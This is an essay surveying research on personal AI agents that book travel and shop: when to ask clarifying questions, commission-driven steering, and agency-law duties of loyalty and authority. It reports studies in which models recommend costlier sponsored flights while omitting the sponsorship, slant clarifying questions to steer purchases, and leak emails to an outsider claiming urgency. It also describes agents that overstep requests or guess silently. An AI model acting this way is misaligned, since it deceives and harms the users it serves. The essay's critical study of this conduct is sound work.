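Inferring intent avoids mistakes like the bus to Maine, but it has no obvious stopping point. Suppose the dinner ends at ten and the next flight home is in the morning. The agent infers that the user needs a bed and books a hotel. Each step is sensible, but the user was going to stay with the friend who is hosting the dinner. Almost any overreach can be justified as an inference about what the user wanted. Users already complain about ignored instructions and abandoned plans, which is a reason to limit how freely agents reinterpret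 what they are told.

A mixed policy looks better than either. The agent would infer freely how to do what the user asked, but read the request narrowly when deciding whether it may do anything more, such as exceed a stated budget, contact someone new or buy a second item. This fits the reactions of the students whose email OpenClaw sent without a preview, most of whom thought the text was fine. Under this policy, the agent could work out the right Portland and the best airport, but it would not book a hotel. Whether to book a return flight is harder to decide, because most people would want one, but it could double the cost when the user's only stated preference was about price.

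An agent's inferences would still be harder to audit than its compliance with explicit instructions, but a record of its assumptions would help. Before buying a ticket, the agent could list each detail with its source: Oregon, from the calendar; nonstop, from a complaint about a dawn flight; one way, because the request mentions no return. The user could check this list in a few seconds. OpenAI's current Spec already points in this direction, as KIberblick reports that GPT should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. But the same model writes the explanation, so if it invented a date, it could also invent a reason for it. An ordinary program could catch some of these inventions, for example by checking that the calendar entry exists.

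## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

A list of assumptions protects the user only if the agent waits for them to read it before acting, and an agent that waits over every detail leaves the user doing much of the work. The agent could instead ask the user to settle the missing or ambiguous details that matter, and guess the rest. Decision theory offers a rule for when such a clarifying question is worth asking.

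### What an answer is worth

An agent that acts now should pick the action with the lowest expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added up. An agent that asks first can pick after hearing the answer. To find its expected loss in that case, take each answer the user might give, work out the lowest expected loss the agent could then achieve, and average these figures according to how likely each answer is. The difference between the two expected losses is what the answer is worth. The agent should ask if

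*expected loss from acting now − expected loss after an answer > cost of the question.*

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that "Portland" means the one in Oregon, and that answering a question takes attention the user values at $2. Suppose also that the answer would remove all doubt, reducing the expected loss to zero.

| If the agent books the wrong Portland | Expected loss from booking now | What to do |
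|---|---|---|
| The user loses a nonrefundable $300 fare | 0.2 × $300 = $60 | Ask |
| The user can always undo the booking for $5 | 0.2 × $5 = $1 | Book and report it |
| The user can undo it for $5, but notices in time only 90% of the time | 0.2 × (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $300) = $6.90 | Ask |

The agent is equally unsure in all three cases, and only the cost of a mistake differs. With the nonrefundable fare, it would have to be more than 99.3% sure to skip the question. The dinner in the user's calendar, which made it about 98% sure, would not be enough, since a 2% chance of losing $300 is an expected loss of $6. If undoing the booking always costs $5, being 60% sure is enough.

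A right to cancel helps only if the user notices the mistake. In this example, booking first is the better choice only if the user would notice more than 98% of the time. The wording of the agent's report therefore matters. A user who reads "Your flight to Portland is booked" can't tell which Portland the agent chose, but "Portland, Oregon, cancel by 9 p.m. for $5" gives them a fair chance of catching the error.

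Some questions aren't worth asking even when the agent has no idea what the answer is. If a user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one makes the flight worth $3 less to them, the expected loss from guessing is $1.50, so the agent should pick one without asking. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 70% would ask about the seat but not about the city.

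In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that applies the rule. The agent lists the things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then simulates possible answers to each candidate question, and asks the best question only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, it received five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In another, it received shopping requests from which the researchers had removed details such as size and colour. The researchers compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or asked until they were confident enough, and they tuned those agents for each test. The rule did at least as well as the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

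Dong and colleagues' method did worse in a guessing game when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty, an agent that never asked anything would have scored better. Someone still has to set the penalty, although they describe the method as needing no tuning.

People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) hypothesizes that people ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with complete information.

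### What the rule leaves out

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are about right. An agent that is 99.5% sure of Oregon calculates an expected loss of $1.50 and books the nonrefundable ticket. If it is wrong one time in twenty when it is that sure, the actual expected loss is $15. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was reasonably accurate when they guessed an animal, and less accurate when they diagnosed an illness from a doctor-patient conversation.

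The user also can't resolve every kind of doubt. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Asking helps with the first, but if the agent can't tell whether the clinic's website has registered the appointment, the user probably can't either.

Many losses are hard to measure in money. Suppose the agent can book a dermatologist's appointment on Thursday at a clinic outside the user's insurance, or one in three weeks at a clinic the insurance covers. The extra bill is a dollar amount, but the harm from waiting depends on whether the user has a dry patch or a changing mole, and the agent can't tell which from "get me in with a dermatologist soon". It can still apply the rule roughly, because the possible harm clearly outweighs the few seconds the user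 would need to answer a question. Losses to other people, such as a colleague whose meeting the agent moves, are easier to miss because they count only if someone includes them in the calculation.

The $2 is also a guess. A question is a small interruption when the user is holding the phone and a much bigger one when they are asleep. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty to messages up to a word limit, then a penalty that rises until the message is twice that long. Waiting for the reply can also cost money, since a fare can go up while the user is in a meeting.

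Deciding whether to ask is harder when there are many questions. If guessing each of ten details of the Portland trip has an expected loss of $3, and one question costs the user $2 of attention, every question passes the test. But ten messages in an hour probably cost more than $20 of attention, and a user who is tired of them may start answering without reading. Putting several details into one message helps, as long as the user can still answer it quickly.

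Several agents may also be competing for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this mathematically. Each agent lacks one detail, and at each step it can search the user's records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask the user, who answers one question at a time and only when free. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the inbox contains the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

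They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the user can reply while it works. On the dermatologist errand, it could ask about insurance first and collect clinics' opening times while it waits. They also prove that scoring each agent's question separately can't always produce the best order, because the best question to answer first depends on what else is waiting. Their own method accounts for how the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. The model assumes that a successful search always gives the right answer, but the shared calendar containing somebody else's Oregon dinner showed that a search can mislead an agent.

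Finally, the user may not have an answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shopping tests mostly treat preferences as something to retrieve, when users often form them during the conversation, from examples and explanations. "Do you want a flexible fare?" is much easier to answer when the agent gives the prices, such as "$239 if you want to be able to cancel, $164 if not."

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

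An agent has to notice that a request is missing information before it can apply any rule about when to ask. Most tests of this involve programming or online research, where a computer can check the result, and most use a second language model to play the user. Researchers usually remove some information from a complete task and measure how much the agent recovers by asking.

In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 500 real software problems as vaguer summaries. Agents received the full description, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who knew the missing details. When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents' success rates rose by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1, a weaker model from Meta, reached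 54% of its own. Some of the gain may have come from extra help, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing.

The agents didn't ask for clarification unless they were instructed to. Most of the six models, all now old, also had trouble telling a vague description from a complete one, although two Claude models were right 84% and 89% of the time.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested models from early 2026 and let them decide whether to ask. The 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, contain 1,131 gaps: missing values, ambiguous wording and contradictory instructions. The models can question a simulated person, who answers only if the question is about one of the gaps. The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

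| Model | Database, told everything | Database, had to ask | Software, told everything | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

The drop is very large, but the scoring exaggerates it. An agent fails the whole task if it misses one gap, even though some missed details on an errand would matter little to the user. Tasks have nearly four gaps each, and an agent that resolved each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently of the others, would resolve all four only 41% of the time.

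A second score, Ask-F1, gives partial credit and also penalises needless questions. It combines precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

*Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).*

An agent that resolves four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had recall and precision of about 62% each. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 15% of the gaps, mostly because it started work without asking.

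The agent couldn't see many of the gaps at the start. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude the database task descriptions but no way to explore the databases, its recall fell from 63% to 11%. The $50 bag fee is the same kind of gap, since the agent can't ask about the fee until it opens the page that mentions it. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss these gaps.

Agents can also succeed by guessing, which a success rate doesn't show. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents tasks on websites, along with images from the user's point of view. In one part of the test, four models produced 78 successful runs out of 112. In 69 of the 78, the agent happened to choose the right item while at least two were still plausible. In just three, the agent had received an answer from the user before choosing.

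Agents that do notice several possibilities often keep searching. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) present DiscoBench, a test of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities built in. For example, a question might fit several films by the same director, and the simulated user has the clue that identifies the right one. The best of 11 models answered 43% of the questions correctly. Across nine models, agents got past an ambiguity 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched a lot and then guessed.

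This doesn't prove that more searching makes a guess worse, because the agents chose when to keep searching and may have done so on the harder ambiguities. The advantage of asking is too large for that to explain, although the simulated user always had the right clue ready.

Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised the average share of correct answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Asking good questions was also a different skill from noticing when to ask. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question in every 14 tasks, but nearly 95% of its questions were good.

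### The right question at the right time

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) removed details from longer tasks in office work, software and tool use to make 285 incomplete versions. They then ran agents on each version to see whether the missing detail mattered. Agents always failed without some details and did fine without others. This test is close to what the rule requires, since a detail that doesn't affect the result isn't worth asking about.

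GPT-5.2 asked often and recovered a lot of its lost performance, but gained little per question. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only a small fraction of runs and gained much more per question. Models that rarely asked too many questions tended to ask too few, so switching models may only replace one fault with the other. Pu and colleagues also varied the description of the user, from an available supervisor to a busy executive. When the user seemed busier, the agents asked fewer questions, gained more from each and failed more often. It makes sense to ask a busy user fewer questions, but this result doesn't show that the agents struck the right balance.

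Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of these incomplete tasks to measure how long an answer stays useful. In over 6,000 runs with four models, they supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the work, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

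| When the agent got the missing detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal early does almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but most of that benefit is gone by 30% of the way through the task. Missing inputs matter less at first, and agents can sometimes work them out. But correcting the agent at 90% did more harm than good, perhaps because it had too little time left to redo its work.

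Gulati and colleagues reported that in software tasks with missing rules and limits, clarification 90% of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%. This result doesn't support their conclusion that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Some of the groups are also very small.

The agents were poor at choosing when to ask. In 300 further runs where they could ask at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

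In the Portland errand, the city is part of the goal, so the agent should settle which Portland the user means before it searches for fares, and it can settle the seat later. Unlike redoing a software task, searching again takes little effort, so a question about the city is useful until the agent buys the ticket. Asking after twenty minutes of searching the wrong fares is late, but it can still save the user $300.

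### Tests closer to everyday errands

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test of current models, gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some out-of-date records, while an operator knows several facts that the records lack. In one task, the first van has to be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. A computer can work out exactly which deadline matters, even though the two sound equally important.

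OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the four models. When it knew all the facts, its first plans had an average loss of 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan nobody could carry out. When it had to ask, the loss was 0.60, and 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out.

Asking more questions did not reliably uncover the facts that mattered. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32 to 41% of similar facts that didn't. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of what mattered. Current models seem fairly good at recognizing that they should ask but poor at choosing what to ask.

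The test is stricter than an ordinary conversation because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing, though a real user would often reply with the fact the agent needs.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions with one of the agents. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people rejected it without giving the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. They said things like "no, that won't work", and the agent had to find out why. Yet the agent's first plans failed less often with people (33%) than with the simulated user (49%), so using a simulated user doesn't simply make a test easier. The participants were reading from notes the researchers gave them, and users with their own errands may behave differently.

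Shopping tests make similar simplifications. *EComAgentBench* (2026) scripts the shopper's answers. If a question contains a word such as "stars" or "reviews", the shopper replies that the product needs at least 3.5 stars. If it contains none of the expected words, the shopper asks the agent to be more specific. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), each question uses up some of the shopper's patience, and a purchase that the shopper refuses uses up twice as much. One version of its instructions advises a confident agent to show the shopper a product instead of asking, since the shopper will explain what is wrong with it. An agent could likewise show a user a flight before paying for it.

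None of these experiments tested dots, Muse or Instinct with their actual users. They are good evidence that language models have been bad at deciding when to ask, but they don't measure how often a particular product guesses when it should have asked.

### Training agents to ask better questions

One remedy is to reward questions for the information they produce. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, the clarifier, which watches an agent at work and can step in with a question after each tool call. The tasks came from a simulated customer-service test in which users want to change orders or flights. Training went as follows:

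1. The clarifier sees the conversation so far and proposes several questions. It may also choose to ask nothing.
2. A simulated user answers each question, but reveals useful details only if the question is specific and relevant.
3. The same model estimates how probable the user's true goal is, before and after the answer. The researchers know the goal, but the agent doesn't.
4. The reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the words of the goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero.
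5. Training then makes the questions that scored above the group's average more likely.

In a simplified version of the Portland errand, the user means either Oregon or Maine, and the clarifier assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% before asking. If the user clearly answers Oregon, the reward is ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.22. If the answer is clearly Maine, the reward is ln(1 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.61. The average reward, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.50.

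Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times its size asked twice as often and lowered success slightly. Training used only retail tasks, but the gain was larger on airline tasks, at 5.4 points. With just 50 airline tasks, I'd treat that figure only as encouraging. Allowing more questions helped up to a point, after which success levelled off or fell. Vague requests were not the main problem for the weaker agents, one of which succeeded only 18% of the time even when it knew everything the user wanted.

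However, the most informative question is not always the most valuable. If the agent has no idea which seat the user prefers, asking about it would earn an average of 0.69, more than asking about the city. The reward does not account for the $300. In practice, the true goal contains only what the task requires, so asking about a seat the user never cared about would earn nothing. But when two details are both in the goal, the clarifier earns nothing extra for asking about the one that is more expensive to get wrong.

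Elfeki and colleagues tried a different reward, based on Ask-F1, which directly penalizes needless questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this reward asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on software tasks also improved its performance on database tasks, and vice versa.

The other remedy divides the work between agents without changing the model. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, point out that developers have mostly optimised agents to work without help. In their system, one agent detects missing details and another writes the code. On the Portland errand, the first agent would notice that the request names no state and ask the user which one they meant. The second would then search for flights.

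With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the divided system solved 69.4% of the vague versions of software problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Its score was close to that of agents given the full description. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

The detecting agent is still a language model, and it can misjudge whether something is missing. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. CONTRA's method looks broadly for questions, then keeps only those that pass a check. With up to five questions per task, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones on all four coding agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5. The comparison comes from the rival method's developers and covers only code, where a program can show whether an answer would change anything.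 A personal agent would find it harder to check, without asking, whether a user would rather fly at 5:40 to save $46.

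## Whose interests does the agent serve when it fills the gaps?

In the cases so far, the agent has tried to work out what the user wants, even when it guessed wrong. But a provider that earns a commission on only some flights has a reason to prefer guesses that lead to those flights, and a user who asks for a "cheap" flight leaves the agent room to favor them. People have used paid intermediaries for centuries, so the law already has rules for this conflict of interest.

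### What a human agent owes

In American law, a person who acts as an agent for someone else, the principal, owes them a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, takes the terms of this duty from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that courts widely treat as authoritative. The agent must put the principal's interests first, keep the principal's information confidential, and report facts the principal would want to know. The agent may not take a secret profit, such as an undisclosed commission, or serve a second principal unless everyone involved gives informed consent.

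An agent who breaks these rules may have to hand over any profit as well as pay for any harm. An agent can also breach the duty without causing harm. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight to Portland on Friday. Two nonstop flights leave at about nine, one for $164 and one for $176, and the second airline pays the agent's provider an 8% commission, or about $14. If the agent books the second, the user pays $12 more and still gets what she asked for. The confirmation shows only the booked flight and its price, so she doesn't see the cheaper one. If she had asked for "the cheapest nonstop after eight", a quick search would show that the agent hadn't followed her request. But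 several flights count as "cheap", so the provider can choose among them by commission without breaking any instruction.

An honest agent might also have chosen the $176 flight, perhaps because that airline is more punctual, so even a user who notices the $12 difference can't tell why she paid it. Few people would investigate so small an amount, but overpaying by 1% on the $1 billion or more that people spend through Instinct each year would add up to at least $10 million.

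### What sways a shopping agent

Agents have biases even when nobody pays for those biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this in a mock online shop where an agent chose one product from a page. The experiments shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels at random. Each of three models made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

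The researchers then fitted a model that scores every product. Adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being the one bought by *e* to the power *b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and raises a 10% chance of purchase to 24.3%. A price increase lowers the score by 1.62 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old, so the badge offsets a 92% higher price (1.62 × ln 1.92 ≈ 1.06).

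| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase with a "sponsored" label (10% without) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" badge (10% without) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that the badge offsets | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that a move from the second row to the first offsets | about 100% | about 100% | about 17% |

Agents are slightly less likely to choose a product labelled as an advertisement and much more likely to choose one the shop endorses, although the shop may have commercial reasons for its endorsement too. Telling the agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect. Telling them to prioritize price as well made the endorsement much less influential, so a user who writes "cheap" may get some protection from it. Sellers can also influence the choice. When a second model rewrote one product's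 description, that product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, though three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect.

Those models are old, but a later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports effects in the same directions and covers GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on real shoppers, over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people do, and rank had less effect on which ones they inspected. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, meaning they did less intermediate work before choosing. Reasoning costs the provider money, so a provider that cuts back on it may sell a more biased agent even if it takes no commission.

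More reasoning may not solve the problem, though. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) covers six leading models and a wider range of nudges, which are page features designed to influence a choice. The models were highly susceptible, and extra reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not eliminate the susceptibility.

Some bias may come from the company that trained the model. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, asked models to recommend coding agents and found that they tended to favour their own maker's product, although GPT models sometimes recommended Claude.

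### When the provider has a favourite

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested the commission problem using flight recommendations. They gave 23 models a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes and the user doesn't see. The prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at nearly half the price.

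Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer. A personal agent that reads a user's inbox would easily be able to tell which group the user belongs to.

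In a second test, the user asked for a particular unsponsored airline. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. The models misled users by omission, which the disclosure rule is meant to prevent.

All of these models are at least a year old. The test shows how little a provider would have to do to steer a model toward a sponsored option, but not that any provider writes such a prompt. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest isn't a dependable remedy either. Many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every case.

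A provider could also influence the clarifying question instead of the recommendation. For example, a sponsored flight might have more legroom while its rival lands earlier, and both have wifi. The agent asks, "Which matters more to you, legroom or wifi?" The user truthfully answers legroom and gets the sponsored flight, even though she cares most about landing early, because the question left out arrival time.

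Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an agent's questions can steer a purchase, using invented products and simulated shoppers. One model asked the shopper a question, and a second model chose a product without knowing which was sponsored. When the questions were neutral, the second model chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. A mild hint that the platform would benefit changed nothing. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 choices became worse for the shopper, and none became better.

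Keeping commission rates away from the part of the agent that chooses is therefore not enough, and reading the transcript may not reveal the slant. A third model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although when asked, it identified that the questions had left out the real trade-off.

Simulated shoppers can't show how real people would react, so Li cites two experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro with 2,012 participants. A persuasive chatbot led people to choose sponsored e-books much more often than ordinary search placement did. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, there was no significant evidence that those persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less.

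### Commissions and advertising in current products

Instinct and Meta plan to take commissions on purchases, while OpenAI has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that these advertisements appear below the answer and separate from it. A user can ignore an advertisement there, but would find it much harder to notice that a commission had affected which flight the agent booked.

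*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes one of the few deployed examples of paid suggestions inside a conversation, the sponsored follow-up questions that the search company Perplexity has reportedly dropped. It also explains that such suggestions are hard to label because good advice, such as "Check reviews before buying", may also promote a review site.

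Amazon's conflict is more complicated. Its Buy for Me feature buys goods from other shops' websites, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that tens of millions of outside products are eligible. The paper points out that a platform that offers this wider choice may lose commission on its own listings. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon doesn't tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's own products against others, or whether advertising relationships affect the result. They also find that no rule or standard mechanism makes providers disclose such conflicts.

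An agent's tools can also carry advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers (0.57%). This count is a minimum, since many more servers require a login. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links had hidden destinations. Most of the advertisements they could trace came from the tools' own operators, often as links that earn a commission.

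American and European rules require clear labels on advertisements, on the assumption that a person sees them. When an agent shops for a user, the label is text that the model reads and may not pass on. If agents buy labelled products less often, the operator also has a reason to omit the label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item carry a standard tag naming the advertiser and the commercial relationship, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes. This would be cheap to build, but it relies on operators to tag their own advertisements honestly.

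### Can software owe loyalty?

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense. Agency law assumes one principal who controls one agent, but several parties shape an AI agent. One company may train the model, another host it and a third write the program around it, while the user can neither see nor change most of what they did.

Their second reason is that the software can't perform the duties. Loyalty fails when a provider builds its own interests into the agent, or when an outsider takes over the agent. They cite an agent that disclosed 124 emails after someone other than its owner described the request as urgent. Confidentiality can fail without any attack. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a model shop for a consumer described to it and found that a seller could work out from the conversation alone almost exactly what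 the consumer would pay. Disclosure fails because a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the decision.

The third concerns enforcement. The law can keep human agents loyal because those who cheat risk their money, reputation and sometimes freedom, but software has none of these to lose. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty could be dangerous, since an AI agent that served only its user would ignore the provider's safety rules.

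The last two reasons are strong against placing a duty on the software, but a provider does have money and a reputation to lose. The first reason is much weaker for dots than for OpenClaw, because OpenAI both trains the model behind dots and runs the agent. Enforcing a ban on secret commissions also doesn't require understanding the model's reasoning, because the payments appear in the provider's accounts.

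### Putting the duty on providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that software can't be a legal agent, and doubt that courts would extend the existing duty to providers. They want Congress to impose one on the companies that develop and deploy agents, limited to the task the user delegated. That limit also answers some of the worry about undivided loyalty, since the duty would not cover everything a user might want. It has four parts:

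1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent. On the Portland errand, the confirmation could say that the airline pays the provider 8% and that a similar flight costs $164. This costs the provider little, but gives the user one more thing to read.
2. Don't steer users towards the provider's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests. The provider would have to test for steering, and would lose some commission income that it might recover by charging users. Someone would also have to decide whether $12 is material.
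3. Use data from an errand only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else. Providers would lose material for advertising and for training better models.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance. This costs attention, and Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a general approval rule because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

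They would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, where the law already imposes similar duties, so the dermatologist errand might be covered years before the flight to Portland. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, is broader. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and forbid agents to benefit themselves to the user's detriment.

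A milder remedy is disclosure. Cheong and colleagues want providers to state plainly that an agent is not a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) treats disclosure as the minimum if an agent works for a corporation rather than its user. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure has some value but doesn't solve the problem, because the user never sees the options that the agent rejected. They are right about the Portland errand, where a general warning about commissions wouldn't tell the user that a $164 flight existed.

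The idea of a duty of loyalty for technology companies is older than AI agents. Cheong and colleagues trace it to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who proposed in 2015 that companies holding personal data should owe duties like those of financial advisers. The proposal made little progress, partly because a social network serves millions of people with conflicting interests and rarely carries out a task for any one of them. That objection is much weaker for a personal agent, which carries out tasks for a particular user.

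In Guo and colleagues' mathematical model of a market with three products, prices can rise even when an agent always picks the best product for its user. People who compare products themselves may give too little weight to differences in quality, which holds down the price of the better product. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of that product can sometimes charge more.

Enforcing the rule would be harder than writing it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want regulators involved because they expect private lawsuits to achieve little when users can't see the steering and each loses only a small amount. A regulator could borrow the experiments' method and have a provider's agent run the same errand many times, changing only which airline pays the commission. If bookings shifted toward whichever airline was paying, that would be good evidence of steering, but the regulator would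 need access to the provider's system to change who pays.

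## Where does an agent's authority end?

An agent can be loyal to its user and still do something the user never permitted. For example, it might take no commission and find an excellent dermatologist, but cancel the user's physiotherapy session to make room for the appointment. The legal question is whether it had authority to cancel. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which sets out a human agent's duty of loyalty, also has rules for human agents who exceed their authority.

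### How authority works between people

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. For example, if a woman asks her brother to sell her car for at least $8,000 and he agrees, she is the principal and he is her agent.

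Her instruction gives him express authority to sell the car. He also has implied authority to take the steps a sale normally needs, such as placing an advertisement and letting buyers take a test drive. Both are kinds of actual authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably believes, when he acts, that the principal wants him to do. He has to base that belief on what she has said and done, so a secret hope that no stranger would drive the car doesn't limit his authority.

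Implied authority covers what the principal's goal requires and little more. Open Casebook, a site of free law textbooks, uses the example of asking someone to repair brakes. The repairer doesn't need express permission to turn a particular socket anticlockwise, but clearly isn't authorised to set up a laboratory to develop new brakes. Ordering parts falls in between. The repairer can probably buy a $60 set of pads without asking, but should call before replacing the whole system for $900.

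Now suppose the sister tells a buyer that her brother is handling the sale but doesn't mention the $8,000 minimum, and the brother accepts $7,500. He has no actual authority to accept that price, but he has apparent authority because the buyer reasonably believes, based on what the sister said, that he can accept it. The sale therefore binds her. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the other party's. The brother's own assurance that he could take any price would not have created apparent authority. He has also broken his duty to stay within his actual authority and may owe his sister the $500 shortfall.

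A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which DeMott's *Ratification* describes as a one-sided agreement to be bound by what the agent did. If the brother sells his sister's winter tyres too, and she keeps the money after finding out, she has probably ratified the sale. Ratification applies to the whole transaction, so she can't keep the money and demand the tyres back.

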